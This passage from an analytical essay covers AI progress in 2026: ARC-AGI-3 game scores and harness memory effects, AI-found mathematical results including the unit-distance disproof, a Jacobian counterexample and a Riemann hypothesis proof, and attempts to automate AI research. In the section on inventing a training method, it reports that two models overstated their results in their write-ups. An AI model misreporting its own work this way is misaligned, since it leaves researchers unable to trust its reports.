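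Models' scores on the older puzzles did not reliably predict their scores on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost the same on the puzzles, 96.5% and 83.9%, but 72.4% on the games.

The Foundation's yearly contest, with $2 million in prizes for 2026, now includes the games. In a 2025 preview with three hidden games, the winning entry scored 12.58%. It was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. This made its exploration more efficient than random moves, but it still relied on chance to find a solution. ARC Prize ranked Tufa Labs first of three entries for the first interim prize of 2026, worth $37,500. The Tufa Labs entry uses a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

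### Why the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and the models' descriptions of what they were doing. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but could not turn this into a rule for playing. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it to copy the target picture. Similarly, the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues predicted each next position well without forming a law of force.

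The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 wasted moves treating LS20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The two games only looked alike. Earlier experience guided how the model generalized, as expected under the learned-priors view, but here it misled the model.

Sometimes a model won a level with a false theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the same problem in another game, where an agent used a theory of "pushable boxes" to clear the first level and then failed the second with the same theory.

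Both the false rule and the true rule fitted the first level, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds examined so far. But a player, unlike a learner with a fixed set of examples, can try an action for which the two rules predict different results. The early models rarely made good use of this ability.

### Notes in symbols

Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In one plan it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms whose lengths the player can change. In another note it recorded that on turn 5 the player was at (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate trial, where Astra could also run code, it wrote programs for a maze with guards to find routes, handle combat, move patrols and compare its predictions with what happened.

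Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he calls these notes "extraordinarily vindicating". He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is. The notes support his view that symbols are useful, but they give less support to the nativist idea that the format must be innate, because Astra made up this notation as it played, presumably drawing on the code and mathematics in its training data.

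### What the model could remember

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% has to do with memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and the short replies that went with them. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn.

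The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 screens fit, and many levels need more. OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the model summarizes a conversation when it grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

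Astra's results show an even larger effect:

| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Hidden | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | Hidden | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Hidden | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

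Reaching 99.9% required both a better model and a better memory. Under the standard harness, the score had already risen from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra, and changing the settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3% on the easier public games. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in crediting the harness for the 99.9%.

The Foundation chose a bare harness so that people could compare models under the same conditions, and to keep out strategies that a person had worked out for the model. In an earlier trial, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's argument that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need such help, since ordinary people don't.

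This is a good objection to a harness that contains hints about the games. But a record of the model's own thoughts contains no hints, and the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. So 99.9% seems the fairer figure to compare with people, while the 62.7% partly measures how well a model chooses what to write down.

### Rules as programs

Zeng and colleagues went further and had the model write down each game's rules as a program. Their harness, Schema, works in four steps:

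1. The model writes a program that identifies the objects on the screen and predicts the effect of each action.
2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and reports the wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
3. The harness searches inside the program for moves that would reach a goal the model has chosen. This uses up no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

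With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games and finished all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as humans did. In an ordinary coding harness, where it could also keep notes and run code, it scored 58.7%.

Zeng and colleagues tested which steps mattered by removing them one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the check against past moves, 59.2% without the search, 58.8% with the rules in prose instead of code, and 52.4% without the stop at a wrong prediction. In LS20, the version that did not stop treated the refuelling stations as reusable, made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

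Scores on the public games call for some caution, because anyone who designs a harness can study those games first. The Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. But Schema's four steps are not specific to grids or objects. They are domain-general by Buckner's standard, and they correspond roughly to faculties he allows an empiricist, such as memory and imagination. However, people supplied these steps, so the model did not have to discover that it should check its rules against the record.

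### Where the ability came from

The games depend on the concepts that Spelke considers innate, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mastered the games without hand-written versions of those concepts. The grid puzzles gave the same result, but in these games the player must also discover the goal. This counts against the core-knowledge view if that view is taken as a claim about what engineers have to build into a model.

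A nativist can reply that the models' core knowledge came from people. The models had been trained on huge amounts of text and code, including many descriptions of games, written by people who already thought in terms of objects, goals and obstacles. The early models' references to Tetris and Breakout show how strongly that material can affect play. On this account, engineers can leave core knowledge out of the program only because it is already in the data.

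Training the same network on video and simulated worlds with no human language or games would help settle this, but it would be expensive. A cheaper test would use games that break the rules of core knowledge, such as by making objects cease to exist when something covers them. A model that had learned human expectations should need more actions in these games than in equally complex ordinary ones, as people presumably would, whereas a model with only a general ability to find rules should need about the same number in both.

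The scores may also reflect training aimed at the benchmark. In a Hacker News thread started by intenex, one commenter quotes Chollet's February forecast that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". Chollet warned at the time that scores would rise fast if big companies targeted the benchmark, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before the games came out scored at most 30% in the standard harness. This is consistent with targeted training, but later models were also stronger in general.

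Memorizing the public games would not be enough to score well, since the official scores come from hidden games, but practicing on many similar games might be. *Continual-ARC* (2026) offers a partial check, with 25 new games that AI agents wrote for the same game engine. GLM-5.3 Flash, which played no part in selecting the games, solved 43% of the new games' levels and 40% of the public games' levels, so it had evidently gained little from any exposure to the public games. But the new games have the same format as the public ones, so this result does not rule out practice on similar games, and GLM is far from the strongest model.

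Games in another format are a better test. In *DiG-bench* (2026), the player sees short strings of letters, numbers and symbols and has to discover the rules by experiment. It came out in August, weeks before Astra, which left little time to train for it. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and maximum effort, and all 21 with Schema. Astra's skill is therefore unlikely to be limited to ARC-AGI-3, although practice on other games of discovery may have contributed.

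*DiG-bench* also suggests that the early scores understated what models could do. Its makers rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, keeping the logic as close to the original as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden games in March, cleared every level of all five. The Foundation had argued that reading the grid was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could play some games well with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process the grid with Python, which may have made the grid easier to read.

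Chollet accepted that the progress was real, and wrote in September that it had come about twice as fast as he had anticipated, six months after the release instead of a year. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence. The Foundation defines this as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it.

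One of its reasons is that the games are closed and deterministic. Each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single wrong prediction shows that a rule needs changing. Schema depends on this property. When chance plays a part, an agent has to decide whether a surprise refutes its rule or was only bad luck, and it will never settle on a rule if it revises after every surprise. To test whether the ability carries over to such games, researchers could add random failures to some of the hidden games and measure how many more actions models and people then need.

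## New proofs and new methods in research

Nobody knows the answer to a research problem beforehand, whereas the designers of an ARC-AGI-3 game know its rules and have watched people finish it. Solving a research problem may also take an idea that nobody has written down. If learned systems can only rearrange what their data contain, they should fail at this kind of work. Two arguments, from 1975 and 2024, suggest such a limit, and both can be tested against the mathematics of 2026.

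### Whether learning can add a concept

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that learning never gives a mind a concept it could not already express. Suppose someone learns that the invented word "glim" applies to anything red or round. On Fodor's account, the learner guesses what the word means and tests the guess on examples. To make the right guess, the learner must already be able to think "red or round", so learning only attaches a word to that thought. If so, concepts that can't be built from simpler ones must be innate. Fodor came to think that most everyday concepts are of this kind, a much broader nativism than Spelke's.

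The psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do gain new expressive power, and that number is an example. The process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, goes roughly like this:

1. The child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" in order, like a nursery rhyme, without knowing what the words mean.
2. Over many months, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", by matching the words to small groups of objects. Asked for five toys at this stage, the child just grabs a handful.
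3. The child notices that one more word in the list goes with one more object in the group, and extends this to the rest of the list.

The child can now think of exactly seven things. According to Carey, neither of the two innate systems could represent that, because one tracks at most three or four objects and the other only estimates quantities. The memorized list served as a placeholder for the concept until the child acquired it.

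Critics object to the third step. Lance Rips and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the child's evidence also fits a system in which counting eventually starts over, as on a clock, which is Goodman's problem again. A child who never considers this possibility already expects the numbers to go on, so some of the concept may have been there from the start. Carey can answer that preferring the simpler continuation is an inductive bias, which is much less than a concept of seven.

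Even if Fodor is right, his argument limits research less than it seems to, because research depends mostly on what a system can find rather than what it can express. A programming language with a handful of instructions can express every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. Similarly, mathematicians could have written down a proof of any provable theorem centuries ago if they had known which symbols to write.

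### Generalizing into a new dimension

The second argument is about finding new proofs and methods. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, adds a third kind of generalization, hyperpolation, to interpolation and extrapolation. If all the known points are on one line, interpolation and extrapolation estimate values on that line, while hyperpolation estimates values off it. In general, hyperpolation covers every point outside the affine hull, the smallest flat space (a line, a plane and so on) that contains all the data.

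One of Ord's examples is a hyperbola, the curve with height √(x² + 1). Suppose it is a slice through a surface that also depends on a second variable, y, and that every observation had y = 1. At least three surfaces fit the observations perfectly, but they disagree about the height at x = 3 and y = 4:

- √(x² + 1), which ignores y, gives 3.16.
- √(x² + y) gives 3.61.
- √(x² + y²) gives 5.

Ord favours the third surface. Its height is the distance from the centre, so it is a cone, and the unexplained 1 in the formula is the value of y². People may make the same inference when they see a hyperbola of lamplight on a wall and picture the cone of light in the room. The observations did not vary in the new direction, but together they suggest a surface simpler than the slice. Ord grants that there is no uniquely correct answer, since hyperpolation, like interpolation and extrapolation, needs a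 preference among the rules that fit the data.

Ord suggested that weakness at hyperpolation was a large part of what limited the creativity of AI systems. They could blend or exaggerate existing styles but had not clearly shown that they could go beyond them. Ord cited as evidence the apparent lack of any new results in mathematics or science from foundation models. Models that turn a photograph into a video were an exception to this weakness, because training on many videos lets them hyperpolate the image into time well. Ord describes these models as learning to generalize, whereas most systems learn a particular generalization. This resembles the meta-learning of Lake and Baroni's network and has the same limit, since the model was trained on exactly this kind of step.

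The evidence from 2024 is now out of date.

### Unit distances

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. On a grid of whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge is exactly 5 units from 12 others, such as the one 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes all those distances 1. Each point has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65 and 32 at √1105, if the grid is large enough. The count depends on the prime factors of the squared distance. 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. But longer distances need larger grids, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

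OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. In the grid, the amount added to 1 in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Here 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and the choice between such pairs of factors doubles the number of neighbours. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model's key step was to fix the set of primes instead and use larger and larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors. Each system has a degree f, and both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point grow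 exponentially with f. For example, if there were n = 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each, the number of pairs would be about n^1.1. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build endless towers of suitable systems.

People contributed little to the discovery itself. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues report in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then worked with another AI tool to improve the presentation. The nine mathematicians also simplified the proof, using one prime where the original used several.

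The nine describe the step in different ways. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of Erdős's own. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers thinks a few hints would have helped an expert a lot: to look for a counterexample, to generalize the best known construction, and to let the number systems grow while the primes stay small. He would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

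The step looks easier in hindsight than it was. Sawin explains that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed system of this kind gives essentially the same result as Erdős's. Someone who tried one system after another would have seen no improvement, and would have had no reason to try an endless sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree and had also thought of letting the degree grow, but that seemed daunting and such attempts often fail.

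This is a problem for the view that models only follow trends in their data, because the trend here was flat. The step resembles turning a constant into a variable, which Ord suggests as a method for hyperpolation. Constructions for this problem had kept the degree constant, and the model let it vary. However, mathematicians had already used growing towers of number systems to design codes and to pack spheres. The model therefore moved in a new direction relative to earlier work on unit distances, but relative to all of mathematics it applied a known direction to a new problem. We can't use Ord's definition to choose between these descriptions without first specifying the dimensions of the space of ideas.

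### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near each point, so two points close enough together never land in the same place. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant always has an inverse defined everywhere that is also a polynomial map. The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that it does.

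On 19 July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Its three new coordinates are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also had a computer check the counterexample within a day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

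The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For polynomials of this size, more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map.

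Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. This multiplication is three-to-one, because a typical cubic can be split into such factors in three ways. For instance, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is t − 1 times a quadratic, but also t − 2 or t − 3 times a different quadratic. Once the scale is fixed, the multiplication is still locally reversible as long as the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only a little, so one can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of this set-up that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One type of slice works, but Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why it does.

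The mathematical ideas behind this counterexample were also old. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, describes the same mechanism in terms of the tangent lines of a curve and calls it "strikingly classical". Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, reaches essentially the same map with elementary algebra, making the simplest choice at each step. But most of the difficulty was evidently in knowing where to start. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 without finding the map, and the new derivation starts from the fact that the last coordinate of Alpöge's map has x as a factor.

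We know less about how Claude reached this result than we do for the unit distance problem. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the question to Alpöge. The announcement did not explain how the model had arrived at the map. Mathew told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that one can check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Within days, people offered explanations and found infinitely many further counterexamples. But nobody can tell from the formula whether Claude had anything like Tao's picture in mind or found the formula by a well-directed search.

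### The Riemann hypothesis

The first two results were counterexamples. That July, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a post on his blog, Xena, titled *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). Gowers had been relieved in May to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved Erdős's conjecture rather than proved it. A computer might stumble on a counterexample by trying many things, but a proof seemed to him to need a major new idea. Buzzard told Roytburg that models could not yet write a 150-page proof because they tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler.

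The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Formally, the hypothesis is that all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

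In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, raising the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. An employee who is not a mathematician had told the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. The number theorist James Maynard told TechSpot that there was no pathway from such approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

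The full proof, which Alpöge released on 20 November, took a different approach, derived from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, the method uses a polynomial that has each solution as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions. But repeated roots are detected using a polynomial's derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and mathematicians had long lacked a good substitute.

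The new proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves the same purpose as one repetition of a root. According to Alpöge, Claude proposed the length of the chain, which is √X lifts for primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

People guided this result much more than the other two. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since student days, chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right whole-number counterpart of that setting. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps and moved well ahead of Alpöge towards the end. This suggests that expert guidance helped, but the August attempt is a poor comparison because the model may have changed between the two attempts.

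Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so it could not contain the filler that worried Buzzard. It ran to 17 million lines, probably more than people had ever written in Lean, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, and a version of 76,000 lines followed within the week. The proof ended the relief that Gowers had felt in May, six months earlier.

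Mathematicians have had less time to judge how new the central step is. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program that astonished expert players in a 2016 match. The comparison also applies to Fodor's argument. Nobody would deny that Move 37 was new just because the rules of Go had always allowed it. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both in the literature, but the idea that a long chain of lifts could stand in for repeated roots was not. Much of human mathematics would also count as recombination if this idea does.

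### Inventing a training method

Models did much worse at a task in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. The human method was not new to them, so their scores are hard to interpret.

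In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that other researchers had investigated but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample, so general ability cannot explain the contrast. Part of the difference may come from what people chose to compare. The mathematical results are successes picked from many attempts. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote about unit distances, points out that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Epoch AI, on the other hand, measured models against a human method already known to work well, and most training methods that people think of would probably also fall short of it.

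A more interesting difference is how easily attempts can be checked. A computer can reject a false proof with very little computation, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and keep the one that works. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If every attempt requires an expensive training run and the budget covers only 20, the chance is 0.2%. Ord explains the creativity of evolution in a similar way. Mutations occur whether or not they are beneficial, the environment tests them, and over many generations this produces eyes and wings that resemble nothing before them. A learner with a quick and reliable test can find solutions that its data gave it no reason to expect.

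Experiments give less certain answers than formal proofs. A small gain may be luck, and a model can mistakenly credit its method in a persuasive report. Lean, a proof checker, would reject a comparable error in a formal proof. This difference should also affect training, since developers can reward correct proofs automatically and in large numbers, but can't easily do the same for good research in other fields.

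The unit distance proof fits this explanation only partly, because the model wrote it in one go and people checked it afterwards. Daniel Litt, one of the people OpenAI asked to look at the proof, was quickly convinced that it was right. He adds that the best autonomous mathematics by AI has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Checking matters for that approach too, because someone has to tell which problems have been solved.

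Judging which questions are worth asking may also be a separate skill. Erdős, Keller and Riemann posed the three problems, and people chose to give them to the models. Buzzard told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, because theirs are boring, obviously true or obviously false. In the *Remarks*, Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at this too, and at building theories. But the lack of this skill does not explain the failures in AI research, since Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the questions. The models had to judge which approach to try and what the experiments showed. The overstated reports suggest that misjudging the results was at least part of the problem.

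A better test would supply neither the question nor a vast literature. The next ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, may partly do this. When ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, it was still working out the next benchmark, but said it wanted to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which a system makes itself better at improving itself. A game with a fixed goal can't measure open-ended innovation, because its designers have already decided what counts as success.

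One possible design would put people and models in an unfamiliar world with no set goal, let them build whatever tools or methods they liked, and then score these by how much they helped with problems the participants had not been told about. If a model did as well as people after the same amount of experience, its inventiveness could hardly depend on a large literature about the subject. If it did badly but could prove theorems, that would suggest that its mathematical ideas depend heavily on having many known ideas to combine, or on being able to check results easily. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers could give the model unlimited use of a perfect test for its inventions and see how much of the gap with people closed.
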